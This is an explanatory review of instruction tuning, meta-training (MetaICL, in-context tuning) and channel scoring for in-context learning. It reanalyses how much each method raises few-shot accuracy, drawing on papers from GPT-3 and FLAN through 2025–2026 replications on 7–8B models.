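# Instruction tuning and meta-training for in-context learning: gains, costs and cheaper alternatives

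## What is in-context learning, and how can a model be trained to do it better?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In-context learning means getting the model to do a task by putting worked examples of the task in the text it reads, without changing its weights (the numbers, also called parameters, that training adjusts). This text is called the prompt, and each example, an input with its correct output, is called a demonstration. Large models can do this without special training, though unevenly. From 2021 on, several research groups trained models further on dozens to thousands of tasks to make them better at it, using methods that include instruction tuning, meta-training and symbol tuning.

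### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

All of these methods start from a pretrained model. During pretraining, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text and has had no other training. Developers usually train it further, for instance with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a score for the model's answers. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and the version that developers release at the end of it is the instruct model.

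Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Before 2020 it was the usual way to get a language model to do a particular job. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, someone would collect thousands of labelled reviews, or many more, and train the model to output the right label. This tends to work well, but each new job needs its own labelled data and its own training run. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes or adds only a small fraction of the parameters, reduces the computing resources each run needs but still requires labelled data.

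Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried to avoid task-specific training altogether. They pretrained GPT-3, a family of eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on web pages, books and Wikipedia, then tested it on dozens of tasks without updating the weights. Their terms for prompts are still used. A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, only an instruction or the question itself. A one-shot prompt contains one demonstration and a few-shot prompt several, which for GPT-3 meant as many as fitted into 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. A k-shot prompt contains exactly k demonstrations, and a many-shot prompt contains hundreds or thousands, which later models have room for.

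Earlier models could already pick up tasks from their prompts, but they performed far worse than fine-tuned models. GPT-3 showed how much model size affects this ability. One of its tests was LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. A model that only continues text has no indication that a single word should finish the sentence, so it spreads its probability over words that would continue it. Fifteen demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format show that one word is required, provided that the model can use them.

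| Parameters | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7% | 22.0% | −20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 57.0% | −6.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 78.1% | +11.0 |
| 175 billion | 76.2% | 86.4% | +10.2 |

In models with fewer than 2.7 billion parameters, the demonstrations mostly hurt performance. From that size up, they added 9 to 11 points, and the gain did not increase further with size. The zero-shot prompt also used a different layout, so the last column combines the effects of the demonstrations and the layout. The gain grew more steadily on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, where the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores widened from about 10 points in the smallest model to 15 in the largest.

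It is less clear whether the model learns the task from the demonstrations or only recognises a task from pretraining. Brown and colleagues left this open, but they tested tasks that pretraining text is unlikely to contain. In one, the model had to recover a word that had a random punctuation mark or space inserted between each letter and the next. The largest GPT-3 recovered 8% of these words with no demonstrations, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred.

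### Why few-shot prompting seemed to need improving

Few-shot prompting mostly trailed fine-tuning. With 32 demonstrations per task, the largest GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, compared with 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system of the time. It slightly outscored BERT-Large, a far smaller model that scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples.

The gap between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning varied with model size and task. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compares few-shot scores with those of a model fine-tuned on the full training set. On SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, the fine-tuned model reached 95.0% accuracy. Few-shot prompting reached 93.9% with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, 78.0% with the 2.7-billion version, and 66.8% with the older GPT-2, which has 1.5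 billion parameters. On sorting questions by type, even the largest model was 25 points behind the fine-tuned one. People who could not run a model the size of the largest GPT-3 therefore had the most to gain from a better method.

The other complaint was that in-context learning was unstable. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four labelled SST-2 sentences and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely above guessing, to 93.4%. Part of the cause was that the model favoured whichever label came last. When three positive demonstrations were followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of its answers were "negative". A good order for one model could also be a poor one for another. Lu and colleagues found an ordering that gave 88.7% with one GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down.

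The layout of a prompt also affects how well a model performs. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options, and kept the prompt's meaning the same. Across ten such layouts, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, with the open model LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not remove the gap.

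Newer models are less sensitive to the order of demonstrations. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, together with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, on ten orderings of each of ten sets of demonstrations. Reordering shifted accuracy by a standard deviation of about 2 points, and using different demonstrations shifted it by only slightly more. If the scores are roughly normal, the best and worst of ten orderings would be about 6 points apart. That gap is much smaller than a fall from 93% to chance, but it is still larger than many of the gains that researchers report for new methods.

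Whether current models need demonstrations depends on the task. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that, on school and competition mathematics, worked solutions no longer improved the reasoning of strong instruct models such as Qwen2.5 and only helped them put the answer in the right format. Older models such as LLaMA-2-7B still gained from worked solutions.

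The results differ when the task is new to the model. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested such a task in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They placed fruit names on the squares of a grid the model could not see, gave it a random walk over the grid as a list of fruits, and asked which fruit lay two steps to the right. Each demonstration was a complete solved puzzle with the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy an answer. Accuracy rose with demonstrations on all five grid shapes, and across the whole study the gain appeared in nine models from seven families.

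### One film review in three training formats

Suppose that a training set contains the review "A tired plot and wooden acting", with the label "negative". Researchers can turn this one item into training text in at least three ways. (The wording below is invented for illustration.)

Input to label:

```
Text given:       A tired plot and wooden acting.
Answer to learn:  negative
```

Instruction plus input to label:

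```
Text given:       Is this film review positive or negative?
                  A tired plot and wooden acting.
Answer to learn:  negative
```

Demonstrations plus input to label, here with k = 3:

```
Text given:       A warm and very funny film.  positive
                  I looked at my watch all evening.  negative
                  The songs alone are worth the ticket.  positive
                  A tired plot and wooden acting.
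Answer to learn:  negative
```

The training step can be the same in every case. It raises the probability of the answer given all the text before it, which amounts to minimising

loss = −log P(answer | text given)

summed over all training items. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, for example, counted only the tokens of the answer in this sum, so that the model got no credit for predicting the instruction or the review. What differs between the formats is the information that helps to lower the loss.

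In the input-to-label format, that information is the review itself. Training on film reviews alone is ordinary fine-tuning on one task, and it encourages the model to learn what an unfavourable review looks like. Training on dozens of tasks mixed together also encourages it to learn which kind of input calls for which kind of answer. This second skill helps little on a task outside the mixture, because the text doesn't state what the task is.

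An instruction states the task. The same review could come with a request to translate it, which would change the right answer, so training encourages the model to connect the wording of the request with the answer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used this method, called instruction tuning, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* to make FLAN from a 137-billion-parameter model. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. For variety, up to three of these reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review to be written. When they left the instructions out of the training, performance on new tasks was substantially worse.

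The demonstration format puts the task description into the examples. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, drew one task at random for each training sequence, drew k + 1 items from it, and trained the model to maximise

P(y_{k+1} | x_1, y_1, …, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})

where each x is an input and each y its label. This is meta-training. The task changes from one sequence to the next, and the demonstrations are there to show which task it is this time, just as they are in a few-shot prompt.

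The weakness is that the model may not need the demonstrations. In the example above, any model that knows English can infer the task from a film review and the labels "positive" and "negative". *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection to instruction tuning with demonstrations, because the instruction and the natural labels already define the task. Its remedy, symbol tuning, drops the instruction and replaces the labels with arbitrary words or numbers. If "foo" stands for positive and "bar" for negative, the model can find that out only by comparing the inputs in the demonstrations with their labels.

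Instruction tuning can also combine these formats by including demonstrations in some or all of its training items. The model can then lower its loss by using the instruction, the demonstrations or both.

### How to tell whether the training helped

To classify a text such as a review at test time, a model usually compares the probabilities of the candidate labels after the prompt and picks the most probable one. Channel scoring instead computes how probable the review is after the word "positive" and after the word "negative", and picks the label that makes the review more probable.

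Accuracy is the share of test items that the model gets right. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of each label's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items given the label that actually have it) and recall (the share of items with the label that the model identifies). The two can differ widely. If 90 of 100 reviews are positive and a model answers "positive" every time, its accuracy is 90% but its macro-F1 is about 47%. Min and colleagues therefore used macro-F1 for classification tasks and accuracy for the rest.

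The test items must also be new to the model, and there are degrees of newness. Iyer and colleagues separated three, which the film reviews can illustrate:

- Held-out examples: the model trained on SST-2 and now gets SST-2 sentences that it has not seen.
- Held-out tasks: the model trained on SST-2 and now gets a different sentiment dataset, say hotel reviews.
- Held-out task types: the model trained on no sentiment data at all, and now gets film reviews.

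A good score on held-out examples shows only that the model learned the training tasks. The other two tests show whether it has become better at picking up new tasks, and the last is the hardest to pass. Wei and colleagues used that last test for FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type, and for each cluster they tested, they tuned a separate model on the others. They also dropped paraphrase datasets from the training data before testing on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), because the two are so alike. Public datasets often reuse the same source texts, so test material can end up in the training data unnoticed. To catch this, Iyer and colleagues searched training and test tasks for shared 13-word sequences and checked about 14,000 suspicious pairs by hand.

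Comparing the tuned model with the same model before tuning, given the same prompts, measures everything the tuning did, including gains that have little to do with demonstrations, such as learning to answer with one of the permitted labels. For example, FLAN's most direct baseline was LaMDA-PT, the pretrained model it was tuned from. The same paper also compares FLAN with GPT-3, but those two models differ in size and pretraining data as well.

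Testing whether demonstrations in the training data matter requires a comparison with a model trained on the same tasks without them. Min and colleagues included such a model, along with models fine-tuned directly on the test task. Wei and colleagues used an already instruction-tuned model as the baseline for their symbol-tuning experiments, so their gains are in addition to those from instruction tuning. They also compared symbol tuning with continued instruction tuning, to check whether the gains came simply from further training.

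Prompts and scoring can also distort the comparison. Sclar and colleagues compared two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one beat the other by at least 2 points, changing the prompt's layout reversed the result by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found a problem with scoring. Common evaluation scripts took the last number in an answer as the result and misread answers that the model had put in a box, as the prompt told it to. Demonstrations looked useful for arithmetic because they taught the model to answer in a format the script could read. Once the script could read boxed answers, zero-shot prompts scored higher than few-shot ones.

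In this literature, "better at in-context learning" can mean a higher few-shot score or a larger gain from adding demonstrations. Suppose tuning raises a model's zero-shot accuracy from 50% to 70% and its few-shot accuracy from 65% to 71%. Its few-shot accuracy has risen by 6 points, but its gain from demonstrations has shrunk from 15 points to 1. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle more than text, shows a similar pattern. Instruction-tuned models did well zero-shot and their scores hardly changed with four or eight demonstrations, while some base models gained ten points or more.

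## How much does meta-training on demonstrations raise few-shot accuracy?

The broadest early measurement comes from Min and colleagues, who meta-trained GPT-2 Large (770 million parameters) and tested it on 52 held-out tasks. Meta-training raised few-shot scores by an average of 4 to 6 points, depending on how the model scored its answers. Switching from ordinary to channel scoring raised them by about 6 points without meta-training. The effect of meta-training varied widely, from a gain of 15 points on one group of tasks to no gain or a slight loss on others.

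### The training procedure

Each MetaICL training sequence comes from one randomly chosen task. The procedure draws k + 1 labelled examples of that task, joins them into one text without the last label, and adjusts the weights so that the correct last label becomes more probable. In the main experiments k was 16. The quantity that training minimises is

L(θ) = −E [ log P_θ(y_{k+1} | x_1, y_1, …, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1}) ]

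where θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over random tasks and random draws of examples. Only the last label counts. The first k labels are part of the text that the model reads, and predicting them correctly does not lower the loss.

A test prompt has the same layout, with k labelled examples of a new task followed by one unlabelled input, and the weights stay fixed.

In their main experiments, Min and colleagues used each dataset's raw inputs and label words, without writing instructions or templates. Training ran for 30,000 steps and took 4.5 hours on eight GPUs. When 17 examples did not fit into the 1,024-token sequence, the researchers shortened the longest ones and cut text from the beginning, so "16 demonstrations" is an upper limit. Inputs in the question-answering training tasks averaged about 143 tokens, so only about seven such examples fit into one sequence.

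### Channel scoring

Ordinary scoring, also called direct scoring, picks the label c that maximises P(c | x). Bayes' rule gives another way to write this probability:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every label, so it cannot affect which label wins. If all labels are equally likely in advance, P(c) is the same for every label too. The best label is then the one that maximises P(x | c), the probability of the input given the label. To include demonstrations, one writes each label before its input and chooses

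argmax_c P(x | y_1, x_1, …, y_k, x_k, c)

If a language model's probabilities were perfectly consistent and the labels were equally common, direct and channel scoring would choose the same label. In practice they often disagree. Direct scoring depends on the probability of one or two label tokens, and a model may favour a label for reasons unrelated to the input, such as the label appearing last in the prompt. Channel scoring uses the probability of the input given the label, so every word of the input contributes evidence.

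The same four researchers had already measured the effect of channel scoring in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021). They kept GPT-2 Large's weights fixed and gave it 16 demonstrations for each of eleven datasets, repeating each test with four wordings of the labels and five random draws of demonstrations. On SST-2, the film-review dataset, average accuracy rose from 58.9% with direct scoring to 85.0% with channel scoring. The worst of the 20 runs rose from 50.6%, about chance, to 83.1%.

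Plain direct scoring is a weak baseline, though. The comparison also included a corrected version, which divides each label's probability by its probability when the input is empty and so cancels a general preference for that label. Another variant ran the model once per demonstration and multiplied the results, which removes the effect of order. The best channel method beat the strongest direct method by 3.1 points in average accuracy and 7.2 points in the worst case. On DBPedia, which has 14 labels, however, corrected direct scoring reached 71.1% and channel scoring 58.5% when all the demonstrations were in one prompt.

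The method needs a fixed list of candidate answers, so it suits classification and multiple choice but cannot produce free text. The model must also score the whole input once for each candidate.

Channel MetaICL applies the same reversal in training. Each sequence becomes y_1, x_1, …, y_k, x_k, y_{k+1}, and the model learns to predict the input x_{k+1}. The loss covers every token of that input, whereas in plain MetaICL it covers only the label, often a single token.

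### Results on 52 held-out tasks

Min and colleagues collected 142 English datasets for classification, question answering (QA), natural language inference (NLI) and paraphrase detection, and split them into training and test tasks in seven ways. In one split, the training datasets have at least 10,000 examples and the test datasets have fewer, to mimic having little data for a new task. In two splits, the training and test tasks share a format. In the other four, the test tasks have a format or require a skill that the training tasks leave out. For every test task, they drew five random sets of 16 demonstrations without balancing the labels.

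The scores below are macro-F1 for classification and accuracy for the rest. The last row is a simple average over the seven splits. Some test tasks appear in more than one split, so the rows are not independent.

| Training → test | Number of tasks | Direct prompting, untrained | MetaICL | Channel prompting, untrained | Channel MetaICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 61 → 26 | 38.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 |
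| Classification → classification | 43 → 20 | 37.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 50.7 |
| Other formats → classification | 37 → 20 | 37.4 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| QA → QA | 37 → 22 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 44.9 |
| Other formats → QA | 33 → 22 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| No NLI → NLI | 55 → 8 | 34.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| No paraphrase → paraphrase | 59 → 4 | 33.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 |
| Average | | 37.3 | 41.6 | 43.2 | 49.1 |

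Channel MetaICL beat untrained channel prompting on every split, by an average of 5.9 points. The gain ranged from 1.1 points on QA, after training on other formats, to 14.7 points on NLI. Untrained channel prompting beat untrained direct prompting by 6.0 points. About half of the total gain, from 37.3 for untrained direct prompting to 49.1 for Channel MetaICL, therefore came from a change in scoring that requires no training.

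Without the NLI split, the mean gain of Channel MetaICL falls to about 4.5 points. The paper's dataset lists include SICK, a sentence-pair dataset, in both the training and test tasks of this split. SICK is one of eight test datasets there, so the overlap could explain part of the split's 14.7-point gain, but hardly all of it. WinoGrande also appears in both the training and test tasks of the QA-to-QA split, under two names.

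Plain MetaICL gained 4.4 points on average over direct prompting, but only 2.6 without the NLI split. When trained on other formats, it gained 0.7 points on classification and lost 1.6 on QA. It also lost 0.6 on paraphrase detection, where it scored 33.1 both on average and with the worst set of demonstrations. A model that gives every item in a balanced two-label dataset the same label has a macro-F1 of 33.3, so plain MetaICL had probably learned to do something close to that. The untrained model did about as badly, at 33.7.

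Channel prompting without meta-training also outscored plain MetaICL on four of the seven splits and by 1.6 points on average. Channel scoring gave little or no advantage on QA. It added less than a point without meta-training, and after meta-training on other QA datasets, plain MetaICL scored slightly higher than the channel version.

Training also made the model depend less on which demonstrations it received. The worst of the five demonstration sets scored 4.5 points below the average with untrained channel prompting and 2.1 points below it with Channel MetaICL. Training therefore raised accuracy more in the worst case (8.3 points) than on average.

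To measure how much of this gain came from the demonstrations, Min and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks without any. It averaged 37.5 with direct scoring and 38.9 with channel scoring, well below the 41.6 and 49.1 of the two MetaICL versions. But on the QA-to-QA split it scored 45.7 against 46.0 for plain MetaICL, so demonstrations added almost nothing when the training tasks resembled the test tasks. The model trained without demonstrations also received none at test time, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of training on demonstrations from the benefit of seeing 16 examples of the new task.

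### Test tasks from unseen domains

Min and colleagues found larger average gains on test tasks whose subject matter, such as finance, poetry, climate or medicine, did not occur in the training tasks. Channel MetaICL beat channel prompting without meta-training by 9.0 points, and plain MetaICL beat direct prompting by 8.2.

Two results account for most of the plain MetaICL figure. On NLI, its score rose from 52.0 to 80.1, but the paper marks only one NLI test dataset, SciTail, as an unseen domain, so the 28-point gain is from a single dataset. On the QA-to-QA split, the score rose from 45.6 to 69.9, but the model trained on the same tasks without demonstrations reached 71.2, so that gain came from practice on similar questions.

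For classification, the unseen-domain averages rest on four datasets, which cover financial news, poems, climate claims and medical questions. On these, plain MetaICL gained 1.7 points after training on classification and lost 2.5 after training on other formats. Channel MetaICL gained 2.3 points after training on classification and 8.4 after training on other formats. It is odd that the unrelated formats helped more, and with four datasets the difference may be chance. The evidence that meta-training helps most on unfamiliar subject matter is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

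### Comparison with larger models

Min and colleagues compared the meta-trained GPT-2 Large with GPT-J, which was not meta-trained and has 6 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many. With channel prompting, GPT-J averaged 49.1 over the seven splits, the same as the meta-trained model (Channel MetaICL). The smaller model scored higher on three splits, most clearly on NLI (54.6 against 47.2), and lower on four. Its worst-case average was higher, at 47.0 against 45.4.

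Channel prompting was GPT-J's best method overall, but direct prompting worked better on QA, where it scored 50.8. Meta-trained versions of GPT-2 Large scored at most 46.0 on QA. If each model uses the better of the two prompting methods for each kind of task, GPT-J scores slightly higher.

Among the GPT-2 models, the gain from meta-training showed no clear trend with size. When the models trained on large datasets and were tested on small ones, Channel MetaICL added 4.7 points to the 124-million-parameter model, 2.1 points to the 355-million one and 6.0 points to GPT-2 Large. The smallest model scored 46.2 after meta-training, better than the 43.5 of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 without it. The researchers could not fit that largest model into memory for training.

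### Demonstrations, number of tasks and diversity

Min and colleagues meta-trained models on large datasets and tested them on small ones, varying the number of demonstrations, the number of training tasks and the diversity of those tasks one at a time. They first tested 0, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. Scores generally rose with more demonstrations, and Channel MetaICL scored higher than prompting without meta-training at every number. Scores levelled off around 16 demonstrations, probably because longer prompts no longer fitted into 1,024 tokens.

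A further experiment used random subsets of 30, 15 or 7 of the 61 training tasks, with ten subsets of each size. More tasks gave better results on average, but results also depended heavily on which tasks the subset contained.

To see what made a selection of training tasks good, they built two sets of 13 tasks. One mixed QA, NLI, relation extraction, sentiment, topic and hate-speech tasks, and the other contained only sentiment, topic and hate-speech classification.

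| | Untrained | 13 similar tasks | 13 diverse tasks | All 61 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring (MetaICL) | 38.2 | 38.8 | 45.6 | 43.3 |
| Channel scoring (Channel MetaICL) | 42.9 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 49.1 |

With direct scoring, meta-training on 13 similar tasks barely raised accuracy, while 13 diverse tasks raised it more than the full set of 61 did. Channel MetaICL depended less on diversity and still gained from the full set. The number of tasks therefore seems to matter partly because a larger random collection tends to be more varied.

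Min and colleagues had less success identifying which tasks were useful. They trained on 50 random sets of seven tasks and checked which tasks were associated with high scores. Standard, carefully built datasets, such as those in the widely used language-understanding benchmark GLUE, tended to help, while datasets designed to trick models tended not to. Many sentiment datasets also helped, even though only three of the 26 test tasks concern sentiment, and the researchers could not explain why.

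### In-context tuning

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, developed almost the same method at the same time. Their training text also begins with a written instruction for the task, and they used at most five demonstrations. The loss is

L(θ) = Σ_T Σ_{(x, y) ∈ D_T} −log P_θ(y | I_T, S_T, x)

where T runs over the training tasks, D_T is the set of labelled examples for task T, I_T is an instruction and S_T is a random set of demonstrations. The model sees many different instructions and demonstrations for each task during training.

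They tested it on two collections of tasks. BinaryClfs has 204 yes-or-no classification tasks, and they kept test tasks dissimilar from training tasks. The score is AUC-ROC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a random "yes" item above a random "no" item, so random guessing scores 50. LAMA tests factual knowledge with 29 tasks, one for each kind of fact. The model must fill in the missing half of a fact from the database Wikidata, choosing from about 21,000 words, and the score is the percentage of first choices that are correct. The models had between 110 million and 900 million parameters.

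In-context tuning beat prompting the same model without this tuning by 10.6 points on BinaryClfs with five demonstrations, and by 7.6 points on LAMA, averaged over one, two and five demonstrations. On LAMA, the advantage shrank from about 10 points with one demonstration to about 5 with five.

Much of the BinaryClfs gain did not depend on demonstrations. Before tuning, GPT-2 Large scored 58.3 with five demonstrations. After training on instructions alone, it scored 66.3 with none, and the version trained and tested with five demonstrations scored 69.8. Eight of the 11.5 points gained came from learning to follow the instructions and answer yes-or-no questions. Demonstrations added 7.3 points before tuning but only 3.5 on top of instruction tuning. On LAMA, demonstrations added slightly more after tuning in the two smaller models and much less in the largest.

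Chen and colleagues also compared their method with MAML, an older few-shot learning method that trains starting weights so that a few training steps on a new task give good results. MAML nests one round of optimisation, for each task, inside another, for the shared starting weights, which makes training compute-intensive and often unstable. In-context tuning needs only one round because the model adapts to a new task from examples in its input. With five examples per task, in-context tuning beat MAML by 2.8 points on LAMA and by about 5 on BinaryClfs, and the lead was larger for the larger GPT-2 model.

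The paper's most detailed evidence concerns stability. Chen and colleagues split the variance of the scores into parts due to the wording of the instruction, the choice of demonstrations and their order:

total variance = variance from wording + variance from choice + variance from order

Tuning reduced the variance from demonstration order by 68% on LAMA and 83% on BinaryClfs, and the variance from the choice of demonstrations by 56% and 40%. For GPT-2 Large on BinaryClfs, the standard deviation due to order fell from about 3.0 points to 1.3, and that due to choice from about 4.5 to 3.4. Tuning removed most of the effect of order but left most of the spread due to choice. The variance from instruction wording on LAMA fell by only 19%.

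Models have since become less sensitive to the order of demonstrations, even without meta-training. Li and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 2 points across orderings in models from 2025, below the 3.0 points for GPT-2 Large without meta-training. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but meta-training probably reduces order sensitivity by less today.

### Later tests on larger models

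Few groups have repeated these experiments on larger models. One reason may be that instruction tuning, which needs only an explanation of each task, is easier to scale up than MetaICL (*A Survey on Large Language Models*, 2025). Most later work compares newer methods against this one. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025), for example, uses in-context tuning of Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for a method that selects which questions to ask.

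The closest thing to a replication is *You Only Fine-tune Once* by He, Peng and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026). They trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 30 datasets and tested it on 14 others. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. One version follows MetaICL, with five demonstrations and a loss on the last answer only. Another trains on the same datasets without demonstrations but receives them at test time, which fills a gap in the original comparison because Min and colleagues' version received none.

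The table gives each model's highest accuracy across different numbers of test demonstrations, up to about 1,500. Clinc and Banking77 test whether a model can identify the intent behind a user's request, with 151 and 77 possible labels. The last column shows results when the training data contained no tasks of the tested type.

| Test | Untrained | Trained without demonstrations | Trained with five demonstrations | Trained with five, test's task type left out |
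|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinc | 90.8 | 88.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Banking77 | 55.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| NLI | 78.9 | 81.4 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| QA | 80.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 80.8 |

Meta-training raised accuracy by 4.7 points on Clinc, 4.3 on NLI and 1.7 on QA. It raised accuracy by 31 points on Banking77, but training without demonstrations accounted for 28 of those. Including demonstrations in the training data added 6.9 points on Clinc, 2.8 on Banking77, 1.8 on NLI and nothing on QA. The average is about 3 points, less than the main gains reported in 2021 would suggest. Choosing the best number of test demonstrations after testing also inflates all the accuracy figures somewhat.

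The gains were nearly as large when the test's task type was missing from training, but only with long prompts. With five test demonstrations and the task type left out, the five-demonstration model beat the model without meta-training by 2.8 points on Clinc, 0.5 on Banking77 and 3.5 on NLI. It scored 0.6 points lower on QA and 1.9 lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The benefit is therefore small in the setting closest to ordinary few-shot prompting on an unfamiliar task.

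He and colleagues designed a further version to fill the model's whole context of 32,000 tokens with demonstrations and to train on every answer in the sequence:

L = −Σ_j log P(y_j | x_0, y_0, …, x_{j−1}, y_{j−1}, x_j)

A single sequence then trains the model on zero-shot, few-shot and many-shot answering. This raised the best accuracies to 97.5% on Clinc, 89.8% on Banking77, 86.8% on NLI and 84.5% on QA, 2 to 4 points above five-demonstration training. On the two intent tasks, five-demonstration training could still do better when the prompt held fewer than 200 examples.

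Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *More is not always better?*, used MetaICL to train two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and found large gains over the original models. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Llama-2 scored 16% with five demonstrations before meta-training and 78% after. But the original model scored 65% with no demonstrations, so something about the demonstration format was evidently lowering its accuracy, and much of the gain comes from fixing that.

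A fairer comparison in their study is with the same model tuned on the same kind of data without demonstrations. With five demonstrations in the prompt, MetaICL scored higher on all eight Llama-2 test sets that have accuracy scores. When each model used its best number of demonstrations, which could be zero, MetaICL scored higher on three, tied on two and scored lower on three, with an average lead of about 2 points. MetaICL mainly kept the model from getting worse as demonstrations were added. On OpenbookQA, another set of science questions, the model tuned without demonstrations fell from 70% with no demonstrations in the prompt to 54% with 40, while the MetaICL version rose from 59% to 78%.

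Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on tasks from CrossFit and UnifiedQA, the two dataset collections that Min and colleagues had used. In their main comparison, the trained models adapted to each new task by updating their weights for five training steps, as in MAML, instead of reading the task's examples in the prompt. With Llama 3, Reptile, a simplified version of MAML, reached 73.0% on new classification tasks after training on other classification tasks, compared with 71.6% for a LoRA model trained on the same tasks without meta-learning. Reptile also scored higher on NLI (83.3% against 78.5%) and multiple-choice questions (77.7% against 76.1%). Meta-learning thus added 1.4 to 4.8 points on this newer model too, but the scores do not show how much MetaICL would add to ordinary few-shot prompting.

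## Does instruction tuning improve few-shot performance or only zero-shot performance?

Instruction tuning usually improves both zero-shot and few-shot performance, but zero-shot scores rise much more. Few-shot gains are large where the untuned model did badly even with demonstrations, and small where it was already strong or had a well-chosen prompt. The format of the training data also matters, since some models trained only on prompts without demonstrations did worse when given demonstrations at test time.

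### FLAN before and after tuning

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on each type of task using a version trained only on the other types. They took at most 30,000 examples from each training dataset and formatted each with one of that dataset's ten templates, chosen at random. Classification prompts ended with a list of the permitted answers. Without such a list, a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", which leaves the word "yes" with a low probability.

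Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10 of them. These results use the best template for each dataset, chosen on separate development data.

In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues included demonstrations in both the training and test prompts. Each prompt held as many randomly chosen demonstrations as fit into 960 tokens, up to 16, and each demonstration repeated the instruction. Demonstrations of a held-out task appeared only at test time.

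The table below averages results from the paper's appendix over 24 test sets. Translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. "Closed-book" questions come without a passage to consult.

| Task type | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (6 language directions) | 10.0 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 33.0 |
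| Sentiment (4 datasets) | 63.5 | 82.1 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| Closed-book questions (ARC-easy, ARC-challenge, TriviaQA) | 45.6 | 61.8 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| NLI (9 datasets) | 44.1 | 47.7 | 54.1 | 59.0 |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ, OpenBookQA) | 61.4 | 65.3 | 78.8 | 80.4 |

In translation, instruction tuning tripled the zero-shot score but added only 1.3 points to the few-shot score. The untuned model's main problem was not recognizing that it should translate, and a few demonstrations were enough to fix that. Sentiment analysis and closed-book question answering show the same pattern, with tuning adding 20 to 25 points zero-shot but only 5 to 7 points few-shot.

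The few-shot gain looks larger on NLI (11 points) and reading comprehension (15 points), but much of each gain comes from one dataset. On CommitmentBank, an NLI dataset with only 56 test examples, the few-shot score rose from 34.4 to 82.6. Without that dataset, the NLI gain falls to 6.6 points. On OpenBookQA, the few-shot score rose from 50.6 to 77.2. The model tested on OpenBookQA had still been trained on ARC, which also tests school science, because Wei and colleagues had classified ARC as closed-book question answering.

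The prompts also favour FLAN, because LaMDA-PT received at most ten demonstrations and unadjusted prompts that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3.

Demonstrations mostly helped less after instruction tuning. In translation they added 21.7 points before tuning and 2.0 after, and in sentiment about 19 points before and less than one after. NLI was the exception, where the gain rose slightly from 3.6 points to 4.8. But on each of the three parts of ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI dataset, FLAN scored 2 to 4 points lower with demonstrations than without. Demonstrations also made FLAN less sensitive to the choice of template on every type of task.

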